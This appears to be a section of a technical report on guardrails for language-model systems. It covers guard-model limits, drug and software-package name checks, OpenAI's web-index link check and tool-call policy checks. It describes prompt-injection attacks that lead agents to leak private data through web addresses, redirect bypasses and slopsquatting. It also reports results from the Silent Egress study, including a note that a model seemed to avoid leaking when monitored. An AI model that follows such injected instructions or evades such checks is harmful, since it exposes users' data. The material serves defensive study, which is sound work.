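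Chunking requires many more calls to the guard model, and false positives add up across chunks as they do across the claims in a long reply. If each chunk has a 1% false positive rate and mistakes are independent, a harmless text of 1,024 words in four chunks has a 4% chance of being blocked, and one of 32,768 words in 128 chunks has a 72% chance. Real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, so developers should measure the false positive rate on whole documents. Splitting can also separate a sentence from the context that makes it harmful.

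Chen, Wu and Hu also tested a less compute-intensive method that adjusts the parts of the model that attend most to the harmful text. It raised the average score by about 13 points while using close to the original amount of compute. But it requires access to the model's internals, so a company that calls another company's classifier can't use it.

In *RST-Guarder*, Zhang and Wan (2026) instead analyse how the parts of a long text relate to one another before the guard model classifies it. They report that this catches more harmful content and significantly reduces false positives, which would avoid the main drawback of chunking.

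### Separating the judged text from its context

Developers can also train a guard model on long inputs. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, describes a model whose training data allows sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, including conversations and records of agents using tools. Tags separate the text to be checked from the guard model's instructions, but they don't separate a question from passages within that text. If an application puts a question and five passages in the tagged field as standalone content, the model assesses all of it.

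An output check often needs context. "Yes, just tape the switch down" sounds harmless without the customer's question, which was how to stop a kettle from switching itself off. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that can take the question as input while scoring only the words of the reply.

It uses a language model that learned to fill in missing words. To judge the reply about the switch, it hides some of the reply's words and leaves the question visible. It then estimates how likely the hidden words are if the reply is "unsafe" and how likely they are if it is "safe". After repeating this with different words hidden, it calculates

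score = log *P*(reply | question, "unsafe") − log *P*(reply | question, "safe").

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the reply better, so the guard model gives that verdict. Most guard models predict only the verdict, and Lek and colleagues argue that this lets the models rely on a few suspicious words anywhere in the input. Across seven safety tests kept out of training, LLaDA-Guard had the best average rank among the guard models they compared. They also report that the prompt had less influence on its verdicts about responses.

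A team could put retrieved passages in the visible context alongside the question, and the guard model would not score their words. The passages could still affect the verdict because the probabilities of the reply's words depend on the whole visible context. The team would need to measure how often adding the passages changes the verdict before relying on this design.

### When the guardrail fetches its own evidence

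She et al. gave the guard models prompts assembled for the main model. They did not test guardrails that fetch their own evidence, such as Class-RAG or a fact check that searches the web. Their flip rates therefore don't measure how often such a guardrail will make mistakes. A fact check is supposed to change its verdict when the evidence changes, so some of its flips are correct.

Some evidence suggests that guardrails of this kind can also miss harmful content. In *RAG-Safe*, Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026) tested moderation systems that retrieve examples for their own classifier, using a small set of texts. The conventional versions, one using commercial services and the other open-source software, consistently missed unsafe content. This alone doesn't establish that the retrieved examples were the cause. Showing that would take a comparison with the same classifiers without retrieval.

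In other cases, a guardrail can't reach the right verdict without more context. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) describes 24 scenarios in which a normally cautious action becomes harmful because circumstances have changed. For example, logging a problem and waiting for a colleague may be sensible on most days, but not when someone has to stop a process immediately. A judging model that received the proposed action and the current state caught all 24 harmful actions and blocked none of the 24 correct ones.

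This is a best case, because the judge had the same information as the agent. The sample is also so small that a judge that missed one harmful action in ten would have about an 8% chance of catching all 24. But the added information was directly relevant to the verdict, unlike a Wikipedia passage about couriers.

The shop can measure the effect of its documents without labelling every message. It can run 1,000 recent messages through the guard model with and without the documents and have staff read only those where the verdict changed. If 80 verdicts change, and 60 of the changes are new errors and 20 are corrections, the documents have added a net 40 mistakes. Messages that the guard model gets wrong both times won't appear among the 80, so staff should also check a random sample of the rest.

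## Checking drug and package names against reference lists

In an exact lookup, the guardrail extracts a name, puts it into a standard form and checks whether a list contains it. No guard model reads any passages, so harmless text can't change the verdict. If the shop's chatbot recommends the "k-20", for example, the guardrail can remove the hyphen, capitalise the letter and find "K20" in the product catalogue. OpenAI's check of links against a web index applies the same idea to web addresses.

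Extracting names from text correctly can be difficult. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a software name checker that, given "Install requests, flask and pandas", reported "and" as a package that doesn't exist. Standardising names can also cause errors, because a rule that ignores too many differences can treat two products as one.

A match also means different things depending on the list. A guardrail can use a drug dictionary to find the drug names in a text, and a software registry to check whether a package name exists.

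### Drug names in translated safety reports

Drug companies collect reports of suspected side effects and look for patterns in them. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) presents guardrails for a language model that translates these reports from Japanese into English. If the translation names a drug that isn't in the original report, safety staff may investigate the wrong product.

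The data came from the drug company GSK's safety database, which holds more than 4 million cases. The researchers fine-tuned a translation model using 131,037 reports in four languages, 58,855 of them Japanese. Drug-safety experts then reviewed its translations of 210 Japanese reports. They found a wrong drug name or other wrong drug information in 127 and judged only 73 clinically accurate. A current model would probably do much better, but this one made many errors for the guardrails to catch.

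The lookup, called MISMATCH, searches the Japanese report and the English translation for terms in two dictionaries. One is GSK's own list of drugs, and the other is MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary with about 28,000 preferred terms, which covers the side effects. If *S* is the set of terms found in the source and *T* the set found in the translation, then

terms to flag = (*S* − *T*) ∪ (*T* − *S*),

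which means every term that appears in one text but not the other. The drug dictionary links trade names to generic names, so a report that says "Panadol" should match a translation that says "paracetamol". When any term is left over, the case goes to a person or to an automatic correction step.

In a random sample of 20 of the 210 cases, MISMATCH flagged every drug name that reviewers judged the model had made up. This is encouraging but not strong evidence. Even if each of the 20 cases had contained one such name, catching all 20 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%.

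The check missed some misspelled names. If the translation misspells a drug throughout, the guardrail finds no English match for the Japanese name and flags it. But if the translation also spells the drug correctly once, the guardrail matches that mention and doesn't flag the misspellings. The guardrail can't recognize a drug in either text if the dictionary lacks it, so an incomplete list leads to false negatives here.

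The lookup raised many alarms for side effects, even on human translations. Hakim and colleagues suggest this is because side effect names contain more ordinary words. A guardrail that held back every report with an unmatched side effect would therefore hold back many good translations.

A reference list can reveal errors even when it is incomplete. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes a system that compares extracted directions with a medication catalogue, which for some drugs has only a few of the nine values the system extracts. The system stops if the directions and the catalogue disagree, for instance if the model extracts "apply" for a tablet whose catalogue entry has "take".

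### What the uncertainty measures added

MISMATCH can't detect whether a document is a side-effect report, or catch errors in a sentence whose names are all correct. The reviewers found wrong dates or times in 135 of the 210 translations and wrong dosages in 34. Hakim and colleagues added two measures of uncertainty to help with such problems.

One guardrail runs before translation. It computes an embedding of the incoming document and measures its distance from the nearest reports in the training data, so that an unusual document can go to a person instead of the model. The researchers tested this with 25 unsuitable texts, including 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles and 7 fake case reports. The ROC AUC was 0.80, which means an unsuitable text scored as more unusual than a genuine report about four times out of five.

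The other measure looks at each token as the model writes the translation. The model gives every possible next token a probability *p*, and the guardrail calculates the entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

Entropy is low when the model puts most of the probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. The interface highlights the tokens with the highest entropy so that a reviewer can check them first.

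Clinically accurate translations had higher average entropy than inaccurate ones, which suggests the model was most confident where it was most likely to be wrong. A reviewer who read only the highlighted words could miss the worst errors. The average for a whole report may hide a useful signal in individual words, but Hakim and colleagues gave only one example of this. The dictionary lookup doesn't depend on the model's confidence, which is a good reason to keep it even if the uncertainty measures improve.

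### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers install packages of existing code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code also suggest packages, and some of the names they suggest are made up.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples. They took package names from the install commands in the code, then asked each model which packages its code needed and which the original task needed. Any name missing from the PyPI or npm list of 10 January 2024 counted as invented.

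The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of these didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. All of these models are now old. The commercial ones were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many of the open ones were variants of CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026.

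| Model | Invented share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, falls within the range of the commercial ones, though both Claude models did better. The best of the older models, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.6%, so the best rate seems to have changed little in two years. But the studies collected names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements and didn't ask the models for lists, so a small improvement or decline could be due to the method.

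*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for people to run on their own computers. When the prompt mentioned a made-up package, the share of invented names rose by up to 45 percentage points. Retrieving real package information before the model answered lowered the rate in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language, so developers still need to check the output.

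### When an attacker registers the invented name

The simplest check looks up each name in the package registry. If the name isn't registered, the registry returns a "not found" error, and the guardrail can block the install command. This catches every unregistered name that the guardrail extracts, as long as it queries the right registry. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the Python package names invented by models were real JavaScript packages, so a lookup in the JavaScript registry would not catch them.

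If an attacker notices that a model often suggests a certain nonexistent package name and publishes a malicious package under it, the same guardrail will let the suggestion through because the package is now in the registry. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

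The attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly, and they often do. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names reappeared in all ten repetitions and 39% never reappeared. In 2024, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one model. Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models invented, and an attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models.

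There are documented cases:

- A researcher named Lanyado published a harmless package called huggingface-cli, a name that models had invented. According to Aikido's *slopsquatting ai package hallucination attacks*, it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the install command into one of its public projects.
- In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found that AI-written instructions for agents contained the invented name react-codeshift. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) reports that the instructions had spread to 237 code repositories and that agents were trying to install the package every day. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could.
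- Xygeni also describes a package called unused-imports, which was malicious. Models suggested it in place of the genuine eslint-plugin-unused-imports.

Aikido and Xygeni both sell security products, so they have an interest in making the threat look serious. Churilov's figures suggest that registration is still uncommon. After about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had owners. At least one of the 25 had carried malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, some of which may belong to researchers or defenders.

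Attackers can also register a name before a model suggests it. At least 23 of the names that models suggested in Churilov's test had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed. npm keeps placeholders for 13 of these names, so a simple lookup would still report that the packages exist. The AI Incident Database lists another case, in which Google's AI Overview suggested @async-mutex/mutex, an existing malicious package that imitated the genuine async-mutex.

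### Correct names that the list doesn't recognise

A registry lookup can also block good code. Synonyms were the most common reason in Churilov's data. For example, a Python program that processes images may contain `import cv2`, but the package is called opencv-python. A guardrail that looks up "cv2" as a package name may wrongly conclude that the model made it up.

Churilov first counted 1,394 mentions of invented packages for Claude Haiku 4.5, then found that 189 of them were import names of real packages. Another 51 referred to packages that existed when the model wrote the code but were missing from the old lists used in the first count. After these and other corrections, the rates for all five models fell by about a fifth.

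Reference lists can also miss modules that come with a programming language, since nobody has to install them and the registry may not list them. Djire and colleagues found that leaving these modules out of the reference list inflated the measured rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov found no such errors to correct, so the size of the problem depends on how the checker extracts and filters names.

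A company's private packages are also missing from public registries, so the guardrail should check the company's own registry first. This also helps avoid revealing internal names to an outsider. Attackers have used such names to publish packages on public registries so that installation software fetches theirs instead of the company's.

A table of synonyms fixes many false positives, but using one carelessly can create a security hole. If the guardrail silently translated "cv2" into "opencv-python" and approved it, an attacker could register a package called cv2 and wait for someone to install it. Raj and Sahu therefore consult their table only if the registry has no package under the original name. This rule leads to other false positives, because "PIL" is the correct import name for the image package Pillow, but a separate package called pil also exists on PyPI. Their checker flagged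 pil 36 times, and some of those flags may have been on correct code.

Churilov's rule seems better. It accepts a synonym if the name appears only in import statements, but checks the exact name if it also appears in an install command, because the computer will fetch that name.

Accepting near matches would be a mistake. Of the 104 package names that all five models invented, 54 were one character away from a registered package's name, so a guardrail that allowed one-character errors would approve more than half of them. For drug reports, near matches could help find misspellings, but a person should then confirm the intended drug.

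A failed request also shouldn't count as a missing name. Churilov treated a name as absent only when two ways of querying the registry both returned "not found", in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A programmer won't wait 12 hours, but a guardrail can report a timeout as "unknown" and hold the installation.

### Age, publisher and an approved list

Because existence is such weak evidence, a guardrail should retrieve more from the registry than whether a package exists. The date of first registration is useful because a model can't have learned about a package that didn't exist when its training data ended. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts any package first registered after the model's training cutoff as invented. If the cutoff is unknown, it uses the date 90 days before the model's release instead.

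This rule would block a legitimate new package that the model had found through a search, so a guardrail might ask for human approval instead. An attacker can also get around the rule by registering a name and waiting, though this gives the registry more time to find the malware. An outdated copy of the registry gives some of the same protection because it doesn't include recently registered names.

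Checkers can also use information about a package's publisher. Raj and Sahu's checker first looks up whether a name exists on PyPI, then gives ten features of the name and its registry entry to a small classifier. The number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link provided 82% of the classifier's signal. In tests that included many prompts designed to provoke invented names, the checker flagged 179 of 823 package names, and half of the flagged names existed on PyPI.

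Raj and Sahu present the flagged packages as fake or low-quality lookalikes that a registry lookup would have missed. But they didn't show that the packages were malicious, and 36 of the 90 flags were for `pil`. An attacker can also add a GitHub link to a malicious package, whereas a publisher's long record of widely used packages is much harder to fake.

The strictest option is an organisation's approved list. An attacker who registers a package under an invented name doesn't get that name onto the list. Spracklen and colleagues consider such a list more effective than a registry lookup, but also blunt and one that needs constant updating. Developers will need a quick way to request additions, or they will bypass the list. Approvals can also become outdated, because an attacker may compromise a genuine package, as happened to guardrails-ai in May 2026.

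### An invented example with 1,000 names

Suppose the shop's programmers use a coding assistant that suggests 1,000 package names in a month. The table shows, with invented figures, how many names of each kind would pass three possible checks.

| Kind of name | Suggested | Pass registry lookup | Pass lookup plus age and publisher check | Pass approved list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right package, trustworthy, found in the registry | 940 | 940 | 921 | 850 |
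| Right package, trustworthy, but a synonym, private or too new for the list | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Right package, but compromised or unsafe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Real and harmless package, but wrong for the task | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Invented name that an attacker has registered | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented name that nobody has registered | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 962 | 941 | 868 |

The registry lookup checks only whether a name exists. It blocks 38 names, 30 of them correctly. Of the 962 names it passes, 22 are wrong or unsafe, including all three that an attacker controls.

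Checking a package's age and publisher is an imperfect test of whether it can be trusted. It stops two of the attacker's three packages but also blocks 19 good ones. The approved list stops all three but holds back 93 good packages, which someone then has to review.

None of these checks tests whether a package is right for the task. A package for reading spreadsheets can be genuine, well maintained and on the approved list, but it won't help a programmer resize photos. The age and publisher check misses all 15 of these mistakes, and the approved list misses 10. Someone has to run or read the code to catch them.

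## OpenAI's check of links against a web index

OpenAI looks up web addresses in an index that a crawler builds automatically. Approving web pages one by one isn't practical, though a company can do this for software packages because its programmers use a limited number of them. Unlike package approval, the lookup is meant to protect private data that an agent could give away just by opening a link.

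### How a web address carries private data

To open a page, a browser or an agent sends the page's address to the site, and the site usually records it. Suppose Anna Berg tells the shop's chatbot about her burned hand, and the chatbot then opens this address:

`kettles.example/recalls?name=anna-berg&injury=burn`

The site can ignore everything after the question mark and return its usual page about recalls, but its owner can still read Anna's name and injury in the log.

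The chatbot has no reason to write such an address, but a prompt injection in a web page or an email could make it do so. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that the user may never notice, because the request can happen in the background, such as when an image in a reply loads automatically. Some messaging apps also fetch a preview of any link in a message. The security company PromptArmor warns that a link written by an agent in Slack or Telegram can therefore leak data before anyone clicks it.

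In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls reporting the problem to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat that May by generally preventing images from loading. OpenAI added its first check, called url_safe, in December 2023.

### Looking up the exact address

The check that OpenAI described in January 2026 relies on a simple principle. If an address is already public, and became public independently of any conversation, it is much less likely to contain a particular user's data. The check works as follows:

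1. A crawler scans public web pages and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the guardrail looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If it finds a match, the agent opens the page.
4. If it doesn't, the guardrail either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

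Suppose the agent is looking up the K20 recall, and a hostile page contains instructions to add the customer's name to the URL.

| Address | In the index? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `kettles.example/recalls/k20` | Yes, because the maker's home page links to it | The agent opens the page |
| `kettles.example/recalls/k20?customer=anna-berg` | No, because nobody has published this address | The agent looks for another source, or Anna gets a warning |

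Both addresses might show the same page. The guardrail stops the second only because the crawler has never found it, so the check works without detecting that "anna-berg" is a name or that it is private. As with package names, accepting near matches would defeat the purpose, since the private data could be in the part that differs.

The crawler's independence matters for the same reason. If the index also collected addresses that agents had opened, one leak could add an address containing Anna's name to the index, and the check would treat that address as public the next time.

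Many harmless addresses will also fail to match. A recall notice published an hour ago may not be in the index yet, and a parcel-tracking link contains a number that belongs to one customer. Rehberger believes ChatGPT treats an address as safe for the rest of the chat if the user typed it in, so Anna could paste her own tracking link. OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking, but its announcement gives no figures on how often legitimate addresses fail the check.

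The warning tells the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. A user might recognise her own name in an address but would struggle to judge a long string of letters and digits. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the same mechanism is called Safe Url and also covers pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in the Atlas browser, and searches and pages in Deep Research.

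A shop copying this check would need to be careful about where it keeps the index. OpenAI has its own index, so the address doesn't have to leave the company during the lookup. If the shop sent every unfamiliar address to another company's lookup service, that company would receive the private data the check is meant to protect. A local copy avoids this. An outdated copy is less of a problem here than an outdated order record, because an address that was already public last month contains nothing new about Anna.

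### Why a trusted domain isn't enough

A domain is the part of an address that identifies the site, such as `kettles.example`. A check that trusted the domain would allow both addresses in the table. If the site belongs to an honest company, the second address may do little harm, but the name would still appear in the company's logs.

A trusted site may also redirect visitors to another site, so a check that looks only at the first domain can approve a request that ends up elsewhere. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* reports that OpenAI's earlier check always trusted Bing, so Bing's redirect links could pass the check and lead to other sites.

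Tenable's records confirm that OpenAI changed the link check, but not that the change closed the redirect route. Tenable reported the redirect problem in December 2024, and its advisory, whose timeline ends in March 2025, lists no solution. Another Tenable advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), records OpenAI's reply of 11 July 2025 that it had improved the behaviour of the link check, but this advisory concerns a different flaw and doesn't mention redirects. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) reports that Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of its findings and that several of its demonstrations still worked in ChatGPT 5.

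OpenAI's announcement of the new check gives redirects as one reason not to rely on trusted domains, but doesn't specify whether the guardrail looks up every address in a redirect chain. Developers building their own version should check every address, because an indexed address can start redirecting visitors elsewhere after the crawler has recorded it.

Between the two checks, OpenAI tried another rule. According to *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, ChatGPT would open an address only if it could do so without changing or adding anything. This stops an agent from attaching Anna's name to a link. But Radware found that data could still leak through the agent's choice among addresses that an attacker had prepared. It dates OpenAI's fix to 16 December 2025. After the fix, according to the press report *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack as a vicious cycle* (2026), ChatGPT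 opens a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user provided it in the chat.

According to Simon Willison (2026), the fetching tool in Anthropic's chatbot Claude may open only exact addresses that the user entered or that Claude's search tool returned. This rule requires no web index, and it lets Claude open a brand-new page if the search finds it. At first, the tool could also follow links inside pages it had fetched, and a researcher used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. As a result, Claude can't just follow a link from a manufacturer's home page to its recall notice.

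Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a third approach. Gemini doesn't display images from external addresses, and it checks links using Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous sites. The link check can protect users from known malicious pages, which OpenAI's lookup isn't designed to do. But Safe Browsing can miss a new site that nobody has reported, and it doesn't detect private data in an address.

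### What a match does and doesn't guarantee

OpenAI says the check is meant only to stop an agent from quietly sending user-specific data in the URLs it fetches. A page whose URL is in the index can contain false information or prompt injections, so the shop still needs its other checks on web pages.

Even the narrower guarantee isn't absolute, because some public addresses expose private information. *The Silent Spill* (2026) measures leaks of sensitive data in public collections of web addresses and cites earlier work on security tools that leak such addresses. If someone has accidentally published the link to a private document, the crawler may record it. The agent's request then reveals little that wasn't already public, but the agent could open a page that was never meant for it.

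The check also protects only the requests that pass through it. Rehberger found that OpenAI's earlier check was missing from the macOS and iOS apps, and he considers incomplete adoption a remaining risk of the new one. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports a similar gap at Google, where Gemini's protections against leaks through images and links didn't apply to its browsing tool. Google has since responded with a fix. A lookup of fetched addresses also doesn't cover data that an agent sends by email or writes into a shared document.

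OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail before they reach the link check, because its models refuse to follow them. It doesn't rely on this, or on a classifier that screens incoming text for prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that such classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks, which resemble ordinary business messages. One attack that researchers reported in 2025 worked 50% of the time in testing. In these cases, the link check can stop the leak even after the injection has worked on the model.

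### What a choice of public pages can reveal

Suppose a site has eight public pages, all in the index, and an injected instruction makes the agent open one according to the customer's age group. Whichever page the agent opens, its address matches one in the index, but the site's owner can tell from the request which of the eight groups the customer belongs to.

If an agent can open any one of *N* public addresses on a site, then

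most information that one visit can reveal = log₂ *N* bits.

With eight pages, each visit reveals only 3 bits, but several visits together can reveal a name or a number. An attacker can also increase *N* by publishing more pages and waiting for the crawler to index them.

Rehberger pointed out this remaining leak in 2023, and he says that OpenAI's technical paper on the new check acknowledges it too. He calls the check "a significant improvement" that makes attacks more complex without solving the problem. He proposes two related limits:

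- The system could store each page for a few minutes and reuse the stored copy, so that a second visit sends no request to the site.
- It could prevent an agent from opening the same address more than once in a session.

With eight pages and no limit on repeats, the total leak grows with every visit. If the agent can open each page only once, opening all eight in a chosen order can reveal log₂(8!), or about 15 bits, slightly more than it takes to identify a four-digit number. Rehberger also notes that requests can arrive out of order. If the site's owner can't reconstruct the order at all, the visits can reveal at most 8 bits, one for each page the agent did or didn't open.

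These limits would help less against a site with thousands of indexed pages, because the agent could reveal a lot without repeating an address. A cap on the number of pages an agent can open on one unfamiliar site would be sensible, though it would also interrupt some legitimate research. Rehberger hadn't tested whether OpenAI already uses either of his limits. Tenable did find signs of a cache in its 2025 research, when ChatGPT answered questions about a previously opened page without visiting it again.

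OpenAI offers a stricter option for people with sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting in which ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of pages. No live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network, so a site's owner cannot learn anything from which pages ChatGPT opens.

According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting disables Deep Research and agent mode, and search results may be missing or outdated. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and data may still leak through connected apps.

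### The Silent Egress experiment

OpenAI's announcement contains no test of how many leaks its check prevents. The best evidence on where to put such a check comes from *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study by eBay researchers. They built a small agent around qwen2.5:7b, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and gave the agent a made-up secret, such as an access key. The user always asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send the secret to another server, which recorded every request it received.

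The researchers tested the instruction in four parts of the page, and delivered the page either directly or through redirects. They also varied whether the agent had to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The agent sent a request to the collecting server in 423 of the runs with malicious pages, or 88%, and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. It sent a request in 99% of runs when told to send the secret whole, and in 77% when told to split it. Splitting made the attack less reliable but harder for a filter to recognise, since four characters of a key can look like ordinary technical data.

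In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final reply looked harmless. Lan and colleagues conclude from this that output checks would miss these attacks. They didn't test a particular output filter, but the reasoning is sound, because a check that reads only the reply can't detect a secret the agent sent in an earlier request.

They then compared several defences, using 30 runs each with the instruction in the body of the page and the secret sent whole.

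| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to leak | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt with an order to ignore instructions from web pages | 67% | 67% |
| Tags that mark web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both the order and the tags | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Block on words such as "password" in the address | 23% | 0% |
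| Block on random-looking values in the address | 0% | 0% |

The first three defences depend on the model following instructions, and even the best of them let more than half of the attacks through. The difference between 67% and 57% is only three runs, so adding the tags may have had no effect. The allowlist worked even though the agent tried to leak the secret every time, because the check ran outside the model, just before the request went out.

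The perfect scores come from an easy test. Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly outside the allowlist, so the allowlist was bound to block it. They acknowledge that a real attacker might use a compromised legitimate site or a redirect.

The last two rows are also hard to interpret. A filter that inspects outgoing requests shouldn't affect how often the model tries to send one, yet attempts fell to 23% and 0%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when it is being monitored, but they don't explain how it would know about the filter. If the agent never tried to leak anything, the experiment didn't test the filter.

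The study didn't include a web index, but an exact lookup would probably have stopped the leaks in these runs, including the split ones. An address with a new secret, or a piece of one, after the question mark would not have been in the index. The lookup also wouldn't have needed to recognise the secret, which filters that search for words or random-looking values can fail to do.

The 88% figure doesn't estimate the risk for users of a large commercial product, because the model was small, its system prompt contained little besides the format for using tools, and the secret was in plain view. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they didn't test any. *The Framing Gap* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that finished products built on such models are more vulnerable. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while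 a model tested through an API, without the product's other protections, leaked in up to 100% of trials.

That result is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 6% under the same conditions. The researchers also couldn't attribute it to the link check, because they couldn't see ChatGPT's internal workings. *The Framing Gap* does support the finding that instructions in a prompt offer weak protection. Attacks that presented the hostile instruction as part of the task succeeded 31.9% of the time when the agent had a policy to keep the secret and 38.1% of the time when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

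### Guardrails that open the link themselves

An index lookup checks an address without contacting it, but some guardrails fetch the page itself. NeuralTrust's *URL analyzer* describes a check that extracts links from a request, fetches the pages and searches their text for personal data and jailbreaks. Unlike an index lookup, this check can detect a hostile instruction on a page before the main model reads it.

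But the fetch can cause the leak that OpenAI's check prevents. If a link contains Anna's name, the site receives the name as soon as the guardrail opens the page, even if the guardrail then blocks the link. A shop that wants both checks should look up the address in the index first and fetch the page only if the address is there.

A guardrail that fetches pages can also expose the company's internal systems to outsiders. Suppose the shop's guardrail runs on the same network as an internal page that lists all orders. Outsiders can't open that page, but the guardrail's server can. If a customer submits a link to it, the guardrail may fetch the page and pass its contents to the chatbot. Security engineers call it server-side request forgery when someone gets a server to make a request that they couldn't make themselves. Lan and colleagues describe their own attack as a related one, in which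 the attacker influences the model that writes the request instead of writing it directly.

The standard protections apply to any server that opens addresses supplied by outsiders:

- The server accepts only ordinary web addresses and rejects other kinds, such as those that point to local files.
- It finds the numeric network address behind the site's name and refuses any that belong to the company's private network, the server itself, or the cloud provider's internal services, which may hand out credentials.
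- It connects to the same numeric address that it checked, because the site's owner can change where the name leads between the check and the connection.
- It refuses redirects or repeats all the checks for each one.
- It runs on a separate part of the network, without passwords or access keys, and with limits on how long a fetch can take and how much it can download.

The last protection matters most because it still works when one of the others contains a mistake. If the fetching server has no connection to the order system, no link can make it reach that system. The shop may also need to look up each link in its public web index before fetching it, which would reject most internal addresses because public crawlers can't find them. This lookup can't replace the network checks, because the owner of an indexed site can later point its domain name at an internal machine.

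## Checking an agent's actions against live records

An agent that can issue refunds or change accounts can do harm through an ordinary, correctly written request to the company's own systems. To prevent this, a guardrail has to intercept the proposed tool call, read the order record and apply the company's policy before the call runs.

### One refund, from request to verdict

Suppose Anna Berg signs in and asks for her money back for the cracked kettle. She would like it as a new gift card, sent to an email address that isn't on her account. The chatbot agrees and proposes this call:

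```
issue_refund
    order: 4417
    amount: 39.00
    destination: new gift card
```

The guardrail pauses the call and looks up the order. It takes Anna's identity from her login rather than from the call, because a misled agent could put any name there. It then applies the shop's refund rules.

| Rule | What the record shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The signed-in customer placed the order | Anna Berg placed it | Pass |
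| The order arrived within the last 30 days | It arrived 12 days ago | Pass |
| Total refunds stay within the amount paid | Paid 39.00, refunded 0.00 | Pass |
| The money goes back to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the account | She paid by card and has no gift card | Fail |

The guardrail blocks a call if any rule fails. Here it sends the agent this message: "Refund not issued. Refunds go to the original payment method. Ask the customer whether she wants the money back on her card." If Anna agrees, the agent proposes a second call with her card as the destination. The guardrail reads the record again and allows the call.

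The last rule may annoy an honest customer, but it also stops someone who has taken over Anna's account from sending her refund elsewhere.

### GuardAgent wrote a new check for every case

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is an early guardrail of this kind. It receives written rules, details about the user and a log of what the protected agent did. A language model plans the check and then turns the plan into a short program, whose result determines whether the action may go ahead. Each check takes at least two model calls.

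One test of GuardAgent had 316 requests to an agent that searches hospital databases, where doctors, nurses and administrators may each read only certain data. The other had 200 web tasks and six rules, one of which bars anyone without a driving licence from renting a car. With GPT-4, GuardAgent gave the right verdict in 98.7% of the hospital cases and 90.0% of the web cases. GPT-4 without the code-writing step scored 97.5% and 82.5%, so writing code helped mainly on the web tasks. Llama Guard, which looks for harmful text, caught only 3% of the hospital violations.

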